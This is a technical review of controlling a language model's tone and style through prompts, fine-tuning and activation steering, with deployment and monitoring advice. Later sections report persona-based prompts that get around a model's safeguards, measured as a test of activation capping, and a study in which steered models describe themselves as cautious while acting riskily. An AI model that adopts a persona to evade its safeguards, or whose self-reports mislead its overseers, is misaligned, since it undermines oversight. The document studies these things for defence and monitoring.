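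Even a vector that pointed exactly at "hooray" would push equally hard at every token. Suppose the push gives the word a probability of 0.5 percent at each position in a 200-token reply. Replies will then contain it once on average, but 37 percent will omit it and 26 percent will repeat it. Raising the probability to 1.5 percent cuts omissions to 5 percent, but replies will then contain the word three times on average. This calculation ignores the possibility that later layers could respond to a word that is already there. A prompted model can use both the instruction and its own earlier text to determine whether it still needs to include "hooray".

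RePS did much better with a single vector because it trains the vector to make the phrase more probable, but it still did much worse than prompting. An operator whose house style includes a fixed greeting would do better to put it in the prompt or have ordinary software add it.

### Where steering does better

Steering works better for broad traits than for specific identities. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average trait scores for personality traits of 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with prompting in Llama 3.1 8B. For imitations of public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A prompt can name the person, which lets the model draw on what it knows about them. Xu and Sheng had similar trouble with the persona of a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids. Their edited models gave inconsistent answers that showed less expertise than those of prompted models.

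Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, beat prompting on tone with a cleaner vector. They start from many concepts at once. If m is the average activation for the wanted concept and m̄ is the average of all the concepts' averages, their vector is

v = P(m − m̄)

The matrix P keeps the directions in which examples of the wanted concept lie far from m̄ and examples of other concepts mostly do not. This should remove whatever the concepts share, such as a common topic. In one test, the researchers skewed the training examples towards a single topic, and the AxBench score fell by 46 percent without P and by 12 percent with it.

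On five personality traits, this method scored 83.1 out of 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75.2 for prompting. The scores were 86.3 and 85.8 in Qwen3-8B, and 82.4 and 70.4 in Gemma-2-9B. The method also beat prompting on emotions in all three models, but prompting still did better on AxBench's mostly topical concepts.

The comparison somewhat favors steering. The prompt was a single sentence that told the model to focus on incorporating the concept throughout its responses, which is a clumsy way to ask for sadness. The researchers also chose each vector's strength based on its results on the evaluation prompts, but did not tune the prompt this way. A carefully written prompt might close the half-point gap in Qwen more easily than the 12-point gap in Gemma.

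### Training a vector to act like a prompt

If prompts often steer better than vectors, researchers can study what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte took this approach in *Steer Like the LLM*. They let a model write a reply with a style instruction in its prompt. Then they ran the same reply through the model again without the instruction, and subtracted the activations token by token:

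Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For sycophancy, the prompt had its strongest effect around sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn either flattering or neutral. Ordinary steering does not reproduce this pattern because it applies the same shift at every token. Nor does the method of Stolfo and colleagues, which moves every activation to the same position along the vector.

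Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a small module that sets the strength for each token from the activation itself:

h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0) and b is −0.5. An activation of (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) gives −0.3, so λ is zero and the module adds nothing. An activation of (1.5, 0.4, 0.1) gives 1, so the module adds the full αz. Training reduces the squared difference between the activations produced with the module and those produced with the prompt. It uses only coherent replies in which the prompt worked, so that the module does not learn to reproduce the prompt's failures.

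They tested the modules on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows average trait expression, on a scale from 0 to 100, at the steering strength where steered replies were as coherent as prompted ones. All the vectors except difference of means were trained to imitate the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
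| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained module, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained modules, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The modules at every layer beat the prompt in all three models, but by a large margin only in Qwen. Varying the strength by token helped considerably when steering was limited to one layer. When every layer was steered, constant vectors did almost as well as varying ones, so most of the improvement came from imitating the prompt at every layer. The later layers seem to redistribute the effect of a constant vector, making it stronger at the tokens a prompt would have affected.

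On AxBench, steering with modules at every layer scored 0.871 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 in the larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. But steering also made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant to the question.

Prompting kept a clearer advantage on format instructions, such as writing a set number of sections. In Gemma-2-9B, prompted replies followed 85.7 percent of these instructions, compared with 71.9 percent for the best modules. In the other three models, the best modules came within four points of prompting or slightly beat it. Some instructions contain a number, and one vector for "include sections" cannot specify whether the user wants two or five. Without the instructions that contain a number, modules at every layer beat prompting in three of the four models.

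Combining steering with prompting worked better than using either alone. Adding a steering module at one layer to a prompted model raised instruction-following from 72.5 to 89.8 percent in Phi-3 and from 85.7 to 93.1 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by six points in Mistral-7B and by less in the other models.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the start of a reply, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the effect and does less damage to a model's general abilities than steering the whole reply. One possible reason is that the first steered words become part of the text, and the model continues in the same style. A model's own earlier replies could help preserve a prompted style in the same way, which complicates the claim that prompts lose their effect over long conversations.

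### Does a long conversation wear down a prompt?

The usual explanation for style drift is that the model's attention has to cover more text as a conversation grows. A 100-token instruction makes up 10 percent of a 1,000-token conversation and 0.5 percent of a 20,000-token one. Models do not spread their attention evenly, so these shares exaggerate the loss, but the added text can still draw attention away from the instruction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists several later studies with similar findings in other models.

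Xu and Sheng tested how long Llama-3-8B would keep a pessimistic style in conversations of up to 40 turns. They limited the context to 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text whenever it was full. The system prompt maintained the style until about turn 36, when adherence dropped to zero. The weight edit kept adherence above 98 percent throughout.

This result is little evidence about gradual dilution, because the prompt worked well until the software deleted it. An operator can prevent the failure by keeping the system prompt and deleting old messages instead. Xu and Sheng tried only a more wasteful remedy, repeating the prompt at every turn. The repeated prompts took up 40 percent of the context window, which was full by turn 23. Each copy was therefore about 140 tokens, so a single permanent copy would take up less than 2 percent of even this small window. Saving context is thus a minor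 advantage of steering, unless the style needs a very long description.

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found drift in larger commercial models. In April 2026 they ran 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each through DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt asked for a sarcastic manner, asked for a cold, machine-like manner, or was left out. A judge calibrated on human ratings scored every reply on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each prompted style was from the model's default manner, early and late in the conversation.

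| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

In two models, the sarcastic style lost more than half its distance from the default, while in Gemini it lost almost none. The cold style faded in all three models but kept 72 to 85 percent of its early distance. An operator might welcome some of the drift away from sarcasm, because the prompt told the model to try to anger the user. The fading of the cold style is more of a problem, because that style is closer to what a bank might want.

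Both styles drifted about twice as far in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment, although all the conversations had the same number of turns, so dilution alone does not explain these results. Training that favours kindness in sensitive situations probably contributed. The study also used a sliding context window, which drops old text, so some of the drift may come from losing earlier replies in the style. None of the three models was among the leading ones by late 2026, and given the differences between them, newer models may not drift at the same rate.

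A model's manner can shift during a conversation even when there is no system prompt whose influence could fade. *The Assistant Axis* reports simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with models running without one. The models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

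Xenos and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B for each method. The table shows the percentage of replies that passed the judge's minimum for the concept, for fluency and for both, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
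| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Their filtered vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

With prompting, the concept faded over the conversation but the replies stayed fluent, while the vectors kept the concept present as the writing got worse. With the difference-of-means vector, the model began repeating itself, probably because the vector kept steering it while it read its own damaged replies. The filtered vector finished ahead of the prompt, but its replies also became less fluent, and the prompt might have overtaken it in a longer conversation. The test used AxBench concepts such as islands and textures, which a model can mention in any tone, so the results could be different for warmth or formality.

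Adding a constant vector does not keep a style constant either. Suppose the vector adds 1.5 along the warmth direction, and a tense conversation moves the model's own activation from 0.2 to −0.8. The steered activation falls from 1.7 to 0.7, the same drop of 1.0 as without steering. A rule like that of Stolfo and colleagues would restore the activation to 1.7 by raising the strength from 1.5 to 2.5, but the stronger steering could also do more of the damage to fluency that Xenos and colleagues observed.

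## Choosing a method and running it in a deployed model

An operator's choice between prompting, fine-tuning and steering depends first on who holds the model's weights. A company that rents a model can't steer it by adding a vector to its activations unless the provider sells that as a service, but it can write a system prompt and, with some providers, pay for fine-tuning.

### What providers offered at the end of 2026

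OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all describe prompts as a way to set tone. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, says GPT-6.2 Astra can sound like anything from a professional colleague to a conversational assistant, and gives sample prompts for adjusting its writing. The guide covers settings such as reasoning effort but mentions none for steering. Microsoft's *Content engineering* describes personality, voice and tone as embedded in the system prompt.

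Anthropic's selectable styles also take up prompt text. *Styles are moving to skills* says that Anthropic is turning users' custom styles into skills and will disable any beyond 30 to keep the prompt from getting too long. *Output styles*, which covers Anthropic's coding assistant, says that a style gives Claude instructions but doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow them.

It is less clear how ChatGPT's tones work. Users can adjust its warmth and choose a personality such as Professional, Quirky or Cynical. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* likens these presets to a personality written into a developer's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that the warmth setting probably extends custom instructions, the standing requests that users write. OpenAI also says that a user's instructions during a conversation can adjust or obscure the chosen personality. This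 would happen if a prompt set the personality, but it might also happen with a weak steering vector.

At least one company, the interpretability firm Goodfire, has sold steering directly. Its hosted service, Ember, let customers steer Llama 3.3 70B with sparse-autoencoder features. Early users included Rakuten and Apollo Research. Goodfire had deprecated its demo and API by February 2026, according to an update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

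This evidence is limited, because a provider could use steering internally without mentioning it in customer documentation, and another company may sell steering. Even so, a business that rents a model from a large provider should plan on using prompts.

### Questions for an operator who holds the weights

An operator who runs an open model can use all three methods, and the choice depends partly on how precisely they can specify the style. A prompt or ordinary software is the best fit for exact requirements, such as set phrases or a fixed number of headings. Any of the three methods might work for a general quality such as formality. If the operator can recognise a style but not describe it, fine-tuning or a steering vector made from existing text is a better fit.

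The choice of method also depends on the number of styles. An operator who needs one permanent style can store it in the weights, but an operator who needs fifty will find it easier to keep one model and store the prompts, vectors or LoRA modules separately. If a reply has to combine several styles, the operator should test that exact combination, because prompts can interfere with each other, and so can vectors.

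Steering suits users who need a dial with finer steps than a prompt can set, provided that readers notice the difference.

Some users will try to talk the model out of its style. In Maiya and colleagues' tests, models with full character training kept their style best, while models given only a system prompt often lost it. The operator also has to decide which requests for a different style the model should follow. A reading tutor, for example, should use simpler words when a child asks.

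The choice also depends on how fast the operator may need to undo a change. Editing a prompt or setting α to zero takes effect with the next request, and detaching a LoRA module can be nearly as quick. Reversing full fine-tuning means reloading the old weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, it started with the quicker step of changing the system prompt.

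If the answers point to different methods, the operator should begin with a prompt, which is the easiest to test. If the prompt fails, the operator can see what a vector or a training run would have to fix.

### Eight criteria and their evidence

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. In the table, a plus means that studies commonly show the method has that quality, and a minus means that they regularly report a drawback. A zero means the evidence is mixed, there is little research, or results depend heavily on the task.

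| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged vectors | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | 0 | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization: works in new settings | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability: combines with other changes | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
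| Usability | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + |

Some of these ratings are more certain than others. Averaged vectors get a plus for reliability on inputs like those used to build them. The evidence on unfamiliar prompts is mixed, which is consistent with Subbiah and colleagues' finding that many of their styles weakened on real writing tasks.

The plus for specificity seems generous. It is based partly on a drop of only 2 to 4 percent on MMLU, a benchmark that would not detect a vector that adds mentions of food to unrelated answers. The paper reporting that drop also lists side effects from entangled concepts as an open problem. The supporting studies for trained steering mostly measured reasoning and instruction following, so they provide little evidence about tone.

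The evidence on combining changes is also weaker than the table suggests. Ostermann and colleagues give prompting a plus because instructions combine naturally in a prompt, but Labroo and colleagues found that asking for two qualities often weakened control over one of them. Ostermann and colleagues also give LoRA a plus, although they write in the main text that combining modules cleanly remains difficult. They give full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility, which assumes that the operator has to retrain, but an operator who kept the old weights can simply restore them.

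Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative rather than definitive. Adding up the pluses would be a mistake because not every advantage matters to every operator. One who needs a single permanent voice, for example, gains little from a method that combines well with others. They recommend changing the weights for broad, lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or depend on context.

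### A bank and a writing tool

Suppose a bank runs an open model with eight billion parameters and wants every reply in the same formal voice. Its staff can describe this voice in a paragraph. Customers don't need a setting to adjust the formality, but some will ask the assistant to be less formal.

The bank should start with a system prompt and let ordinary software insert its standard greeting. If the voice fades in long conversations or customers can get the model to drop it, the bank can train a LoRA module on preference pairs. Some pairs should involve bereaved customers and mark a gentle formal reply as better than a stiff one, a distinction that a constant vector can't learn. Because the bank needs only one voice, it can merge the module into the weights and keep the original weights as a backup. A style vector might work as a stopgap while staff collect training pairs.

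The second case is a writing tool that lets each user move a slider from informal to formal. The company runs its own model and has thousands of users. Steering fits well because the slider can set α directly and users have no reason to resist a tone they chose.

The company has to work out where the slider should end. If the text becomes incoherent at a strength of 4 on the formal side and −3 on the informal side, the slider should stop short of both. Readers should also compare the positions in between, because equal steps in α may not sound equally large. The company could instead use a prompt that asks for one of five levels of formality. If readers can't tell more than five levels apart, the prompt might work as well as the slider without special software.

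Adding a second slider, for warmth, would require testing both sliders together. A third is harder to justify because the gains in the ORBIT experiments fell sharply with three tones. Requests about layout should stay in the prompt.

### Different vectors in one batch

The bank could also merge a style vector into the weights, either as a bias or through a weight edit like Xu and Sheng's. This adds little or no computation per token, but every style needs its own copy of the model, or at least of the changed parts. The writing tool has to add its vectors at run time instead.

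Most operators serve open models through an inference engine, software that runs a model efficiently for many users. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM, a major open-source engine, does not let operators read or change activations, and presents a plug-in that adds this ability. A configuration file specifies the model, layers, vector and strength, and each request can override the steering settings.

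The main difficulty is that an engine processes tokens from many requests in a single pass, as a batch. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, handles this by looking up where each request begins and ends. Suppose a batch contains 40 tokens of Ana's prompt, followed by one token each for Ben and Chloe. If Ana has set her slider to 2, Ben to −1 and Chloe to zero, the software adds 2v to the first 40 activations, subtracts v from the next and leaves the last unchanged.

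The developers of vLLM-Lens have used it to read activations for lie detection in models of up to a trillion parameters. The software can therefore handle models far larger than those in most style experiments, but this doesn't show that style vectors work well in models that large.

Steering also affects caching. An engine can process a shared system prompt once and reuse the stored result for every user. But if a steering vector is applied to that prompt's tokens, it changes what the later layers store, so users with different vectors can't share the result. Steering only the reply's tokens avoids this.

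Vectors for individual users take up very little space. At two bytes per number, a 4,096-number vector takes about 8 kilobytes, so 100,000 users need 0.8 gigabytes. A rank-8 LoRA module for each user, applied to the feed-forward output matrix in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, would take 9.4 megabytes, or about 940 gigabytes for all 100,000 users.

However, an operator doesn't have to keep every module in the graphics card's memory at once, and some kinds of fine-tuning produce smaller modules. *Scute* (2026) describes an engine that served 1,024 customers from one graphics card, using fine-tuning modules of a few megabytes each. At eight requests per second, 82 percent of replies met its speed target, compared with 9 percent when a standard engine served the same modules converted to LoRA. An operator can therefore offer personal styles without steering if it has the resources to train a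 module for each user.

Letting users describe any tone is harder, because each description needs its own vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compares ways to make these vectors. An averaged vector adds almost no computation per token, but making one requires contrasting examples. HyperSteer, a second network, computes a vector for each new concept without such examples, but it made prompt processing take about 3.5 times as long in a two-billion-parameter model.

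### Memory and speed

People often recommend steering because it keeps style instructions out of the context window. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates how much this saves in a seven-billion-parameter model. For each token, the model stores a key and a value at every layer, which attention uses later. Wu assumes 32 layers, with 64 numbers in each key and each value, so a conversation of C tokens requires

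C × (64 + 64) × 32

stored numbers. At 4,096 tokens, this comes to about 16.8 million. A 100-token style prompt accounts for 409,600 of these, or about 2.5 percent. A steering vector has 4,096 numbers, which is about 0.02 percent.

Real models store more per token than Wu assumes, because each layer has several sets of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers per token, so a 100-token prompt takes up about 13 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for the vector. The prompt's share of a 4,096-token conversation is still the same, and it shrinks as the conversation grows. If every user has the same system prompt, the engine may need to store it only once.

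Steering and prompting both add little computation. Wu estimates that adding a vector at one layer increases it by 0.00019 percent. The post's text and table are inconsistent about prompts, but in the table even a 400-token prompt adds only 0.24 percent at 4,096 tokens. Wu concludes that researchers should stop saying steering takes little computation without comparing it with a prompt.

In practice, steering slows a model down more than this arithmetic suggests. For *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built a steering framework on vLLM and measured its speed with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used vectors of zeros so that steering would not change the length of the replies. The table shows tokens per second, with the loss of speed in brackets.

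| Steering | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens | Single request, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 9,194 (10%) | 7,244 (4%) | 58.6 (14%) |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 (12%) | 7,074 (6%) | 56.8 (16%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 8,307 (19%) | 6,854 (9%) | 52.3 (23%) |

Steering all 28 layers was only slightly slower than steering one, so most of the delay probably comes from the surrounding software rather than the additions. The percentage loss in speed may be smaller in larger models, where each layer takes longer to compute. EasySteer was still 11 to 22 times as fast as two older steering frameworks when processing long replies in batches. Newer software may reduce the loss further. For example, Ko and colleagues build steering into the sequences of operations that vLLM records in advance to save time.

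### When the model changes

A vector is specific to the model that produced it. Vectors for Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers and those for Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584, so an operator who switches between these models can't add the old vector to the new model's activations. A new version of the same model may have activations of the same size but arrange them differently. After an update, the operator should extract the vector again, repeat the search for a layer and strength, and rerun the acceptance test.

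Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, is a milder change. The rounded weights stay close to the originals, so the old vector will probably still point in a useful direction. But the best strength may shift, so the operator should tune and test the vector on the deployed quantized model.

Prompts need checking after an update too. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise than earlier models and advises them to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". A prompt that produced short replies in the old model could make the new one curt.

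### Detecting drift by projection

An operator who can read activations can also use a style vector to monitor a model without steering it. If u is the style vector scaled to length 1, the average position of an n-token reply along it is

p = (h₁ · u + h₂ · u + … + hₙ · u) / n

Projecting the activations onto u gives a value p. Suppose p is usually between 1.6 and 2.0 for formal replies. If p falls to 0.9 over several turns, the software could alert someone, repeat the system prompt or increase α. If the software is already adding αv at that layer, it has to subtract αv's contribution first, or the added vector will hide part of the drift.

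Anthropic's persona-vectors research tested this kind of monitoring in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, then measured the projection before the model began its reply. Higher projections predicted replies that were more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, so an operator could catch a bad reply before the user sees it. However, the researchers designed the prompts to produce large differences, and a gradual loss of formality in ordinary conversations may be harder to detect.

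An operator who chooses fine-tuning can also use projections to screen the training data. The researchers used them to estimate how much each sample in a large collection of real conversations would strengthen a trait. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples for sycophancy became the most sycophantic. An LLM judge had not flagged some of these samples, such as requests for romantic roleplay. A developer training a warm assistant could use the same method to find examples that might also teach flattery.

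Monitoring also takes computing time. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-Lens ran about 20 percent slower than plain vLLM when it saved the activations of every token at one layer. Software that computed the projection on the graphics card would need to save only one number per token, which should slow the model less.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* applies projection to a model's overall manner. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as editor and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over the roles the model fully played from the average for its ordinary replies, which gave a vector pointing from role-playing towards the usual assistant. In Qwen, traits such as transparent and grounded lie towards the assistant end, while enigmatic and dramatic lie towards the role-playing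 end.

In the paper's simulated conversations, models drifted most when discussing users' emotions or AI itself. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. This drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on the length of the conversation.

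Position on the axis is only a rough warning sign of harmful replies. Its correlation with their rate in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

To limit drift, the researchers introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum position τ along the axis. With the axis scaled to a vector u of length 1, the software replaces h with

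h − min(h · u − τ, 0) u

Capping leaves the activation unchanged if its position along u is already at or above τ. Suppose τ is 1, u is (0.71, 0, 0.71) and the activation is (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). The activation's position along u is 0.21, so capping adds the missing 0.79 along u, giving (0.76, 0.4, 0.66).

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 ordinary and role-playing replies, which was close to the average for ordinary replies. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, and it did not lower performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent. The researchers chose these settings based on results from the same kind of prompt, so the benefit may be smaller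 on new prompts.

Capping might help the bank keep its assistant from slipping into another character when a customer is distressed. The bank could also try the same formula with its formality vector, which would make informal replies more formal and leave formal ones unchanged, though the study did not test this. For the writing tool, capping on the Assistant Axis could be a problem because requests for a particular author's voice also moved models away from the assistant end, and a user who asks for an ironic narrator wants some of that movement.

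The minimum position also depends on the language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted Qwen3-32B's axis separately in 31 languages. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate extractions in English. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the English minimum. Applying the English minimum would therefore tend to alter even ordinary replies in those languages, most of all in those with little text online.

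The choice of axis made less difference in their steering tests. Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful replies from 51 to 23 percent, and the English axis worked nearly as well as each language's own. A bank with customers in several languages should therefore recalibrate the minimum for each language before extracting new axes.

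## What a style vector can and cannot guarantee about behaviour

Activation capping guarantees that an activation never falls below a chosen position along a vector, but later layers still have to turn that activation into text, so the reply may not sound like the usual assistant. Some claims about steering hold by construction, because the software enforces them at every token. Others hold statistically, meaning an operator has measured them on a sample of prompts and can expect similar results on similar prompts. Still others have no assurance behind them, including the claims that a "formality" vector represents formality and that it leaves the model's conduct unchanged.

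### What holds by construction

The software adds αv at every layer and token the operator selects. Users can't remove the vector by typing, because it is not part of the text. The operator can check the addition by recording the activation just before and after it. The difference should equal αv, apart from rounding.

A user's message can still change the tone, because it changes h, the activation that the vector is added to. In Maiya and colleagues' tests, the steered Qwen model often dropped its character when told to. A bank can therefore promise that it applied the vector to every reply, but not that every reply was formal.

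Setting α to zero restores the original model in a new conversation. In an ongoing conversation, the earlier steered replies are still in the context, and the model may continue in their style. The inference engine may also still have cached keys and values that it computed from steered activations. An operator who switches off a faulty vector should therefore also restart open conversations.

Because the switch is exact, it also makes testing easier. The operator can run each prompt twice, changing only α, and attribute any systematic difference between the two sets of replies to the vector.

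### What a sample of prompts can establish

The effect of a style vector on tone varies from prompt to prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) notes that the same vector for the same concept can work on one sample and fail on the next. An operator can therefore estimate how often a vector fails, but can't guarantee that it will never fail.

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 300 new prompts and no reply fails. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of this result is

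(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when p is 0.0099. Any higher failure rate would produce a run with no failures less than 5 percent of the time, so the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. When no prompt fails, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to 1.6 percent, and with three it is 2.6 percent.

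A limit of 1 percent may not be low enough. If the bank sends a million replies a month, that limit still allows 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The calculation applies only to prompts like those tested, so testing 300 questions about account balances reveals little about replies to complaints or bereavements. The prompts must also be independent. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 replies, but if each question either always fails or never does, the effective sample size is ten. If none of the ten fails, we can only conclude that the failure rate is below 26 percent.

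If the judge also overlooks half of all failures, a clean run of 300 puts the true failure rate only below 2 percent instead of 1 percent. Testing many vectors makes a lucky pass more likely. A vector with a failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, but if the bank tries 20 such vectors, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent.

### Whether a direction means what its label says

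Turning up a formality vector may not make text more formal, and adding a warmth vector to it may not make the text both formal and warm. In Hewitt's two experiments, one direction steered towards a different task at each of four strengths, and the sum of two vectors steered towards an unrelated third task.

Ordinary parts of a neural network make both results possible. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which can be written [x]₊. Suppose a later layer computes

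[α − 1]₊ − 2[α − 2]₊ + [α − 3]₊

The result is 0 when α is 1, rises to 1 when α is 2, and returns to 0 when α is 3 or more, so this part of the network is active only when α is between 1 and 3. Several such parts, each active over a different range, could give one direction different effects at different strengths. Similarly, [x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊ is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, but 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0, so it responds only to the combination.

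Hewitt rejects the objection that such trained vectors are unnatural, but accepts that a precise definition of "natural" might rule out the counterexamples and that some directions may behave linearly. A guarantee has to cover even unlikely cases, such as an operator coming across a four-task vector by accident. The writing tool's operator should therefore test positions all along the formality slider, rather than assume that a setting between two good ones is also good.

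A vector that works well at every strength may still not represent the concept it is named after. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's inputs and outputs can't identify one true steering vector, because many different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. Across several models and traits, changing a vector at right angles to its direction made almost no difference to how well it steered.

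A vector that steers well may be a poor measure of drift, so the operator has to test it separately for each use. For example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the later layers ignore the second. Adding (1, 0, 1) or (1, 5, 1) to an activation then has exactly the same effect on the text, but the two vectors give different readings when used to monitor the model. For the activation (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the dot product is 0.3 with the first vector and 2.3 with the second.

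In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with the labelled features of sparse autoencoders. If a vector encodes a concept, its breakdown into these features should include the one labelled with that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was no better than chance.

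The features may be partly at fault, since their automatic labels can be wrong or too narrow. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a vector's name as a description of its contents. The name reflects how the operator chose the examples, and testing is the only way to find out what the vector does.

### A model's self-description and its choices

An operator might try to check a steered model by asking it about itself, for example whether it is careful with customers' money. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether such answers show how the model behaves. They steered four open models of seven and eight billion parameters to take more or fewer risks.

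Two questionnaires measured how the models described themselves, one covering willingness to take part in risky activities and the other general personality. Two games measured behaviour. In one, the model decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a losing card. In the other, it decided how many times to pump a balloon that might burst.

The researchers made some vectors from descriptions of a person's traits and others from instructions for a game, such as to take maximum risks. They made a third group from the model's own play, by contrasting situations in which it took more risk with those in which it took less. They added and subtracted each vector and measured the difference, or swing, in the model's answers. They counted an effect only if the swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions. The table gives median swings in the same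 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Games: effects that counted | Games: median swing | Questionnaires: effects that counted | Questionnaires: median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 to 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | few | 1.8 |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 to 33.4 |

Vectors made from trait descriptions changed how the models described themselves but not how they played, even at eight times the main strength setting. One of these vectors came from the persona-vectors method, which many style vectors also use. Vectors made from the models' own choices had a large effect on play and little effect on questionnaire answers.

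Vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on play came from surface cues. An instruction to turn over as many cards as possible, for example, conveys large quantity as well as risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, these vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on the games. The own-choice vectors kept 74 percent, but those made from one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other, so they did not represent risk-taking in general either.

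The directions that changed self-description were nearly at right angles to those that changed play, so the researchers could control the two separately. When they combined a trait vector with an own-choice vector, self-description and play moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the sign of the trait vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

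The study covers only one trait. It also measured single decisions, using the probabilities the model gave to each answer, so longer tasks might show a closer link. Even so, an operator should not rely on what a steered model says about its own honesty or care as evidence of either.

Experiments with emotions in a much larger model show that an operator can't count on a vector for a calm manner to change only the tone of a reply, even though the earlier results might suggest that vectors from descriptions leave decisions alone.

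### Emotional tone and conduct

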